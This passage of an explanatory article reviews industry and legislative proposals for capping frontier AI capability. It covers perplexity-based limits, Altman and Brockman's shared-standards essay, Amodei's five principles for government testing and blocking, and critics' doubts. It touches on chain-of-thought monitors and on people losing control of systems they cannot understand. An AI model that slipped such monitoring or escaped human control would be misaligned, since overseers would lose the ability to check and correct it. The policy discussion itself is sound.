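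A more basic objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from step-by-step reasoning. Under a perplexity limit, the two models would have counted as about equally dangerous, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. This is presumably why Pachocki wants to use other measurements as well, but those measurements bring back the saturated tests and loose wording that perplexity was meant to avoid.

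The proposal also leaves out its most important details. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone for passing the first limit, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, which is a research goal and not yet a test anyone could apply.

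### An agreement between companies, or a law

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

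Common standards would address that complaint only if each company could see what the others were doing. The essay does not specify how such standards would be enforced, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay gives governments no specific role. A company that secretly crossed a shared limit would gain an advantage over those that stopped. Publishing perplexity scores helps a little, but the incentive to cheat would be greatest when a limit began to bind.

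Amodei's essay of the same day relies on the law instead. In June he had asked for government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests, as Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reported. In November he extended this to training and internal use. Mathur sets out his five principles:

- Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally.
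- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would have employee-like access.
- A significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to improve its successors.
- Developers could not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

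The fifth principle would turn an if-then commitment into law. A company could no longer loosen the threshold or decide for itself that its safeguards were good enough, and it would not have to fear that pausing for safety would give an American rival the lead. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments fail if even one company breaks them. To address the fear of losing to China, he proposes tighter export controls, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes as a way to keep the American lead large enough to allow more caution.

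He would also let states pass stricter rules and would keep existing liability for harm, so a company that followed the new law could still be sued. This matters because current American fines are so small. A jury could award many times more than $1 million, though only after someone had been hurt.

The proposal doesn't specify the thresholds, so lawmakers would face the same problem companies did in 2023. Regulators will have to interpret any threshold that uses words like "significantly", and developers may find ways around numerical ones. Mowshowitz supports required risk assessments but doesn't see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. A regulator that could run its own tests and block training would at least not have to rely on the company's account.

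Some lawmakers want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. President Trump, by contrast, has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act. A frontier developer may release a dozen new models in that time.
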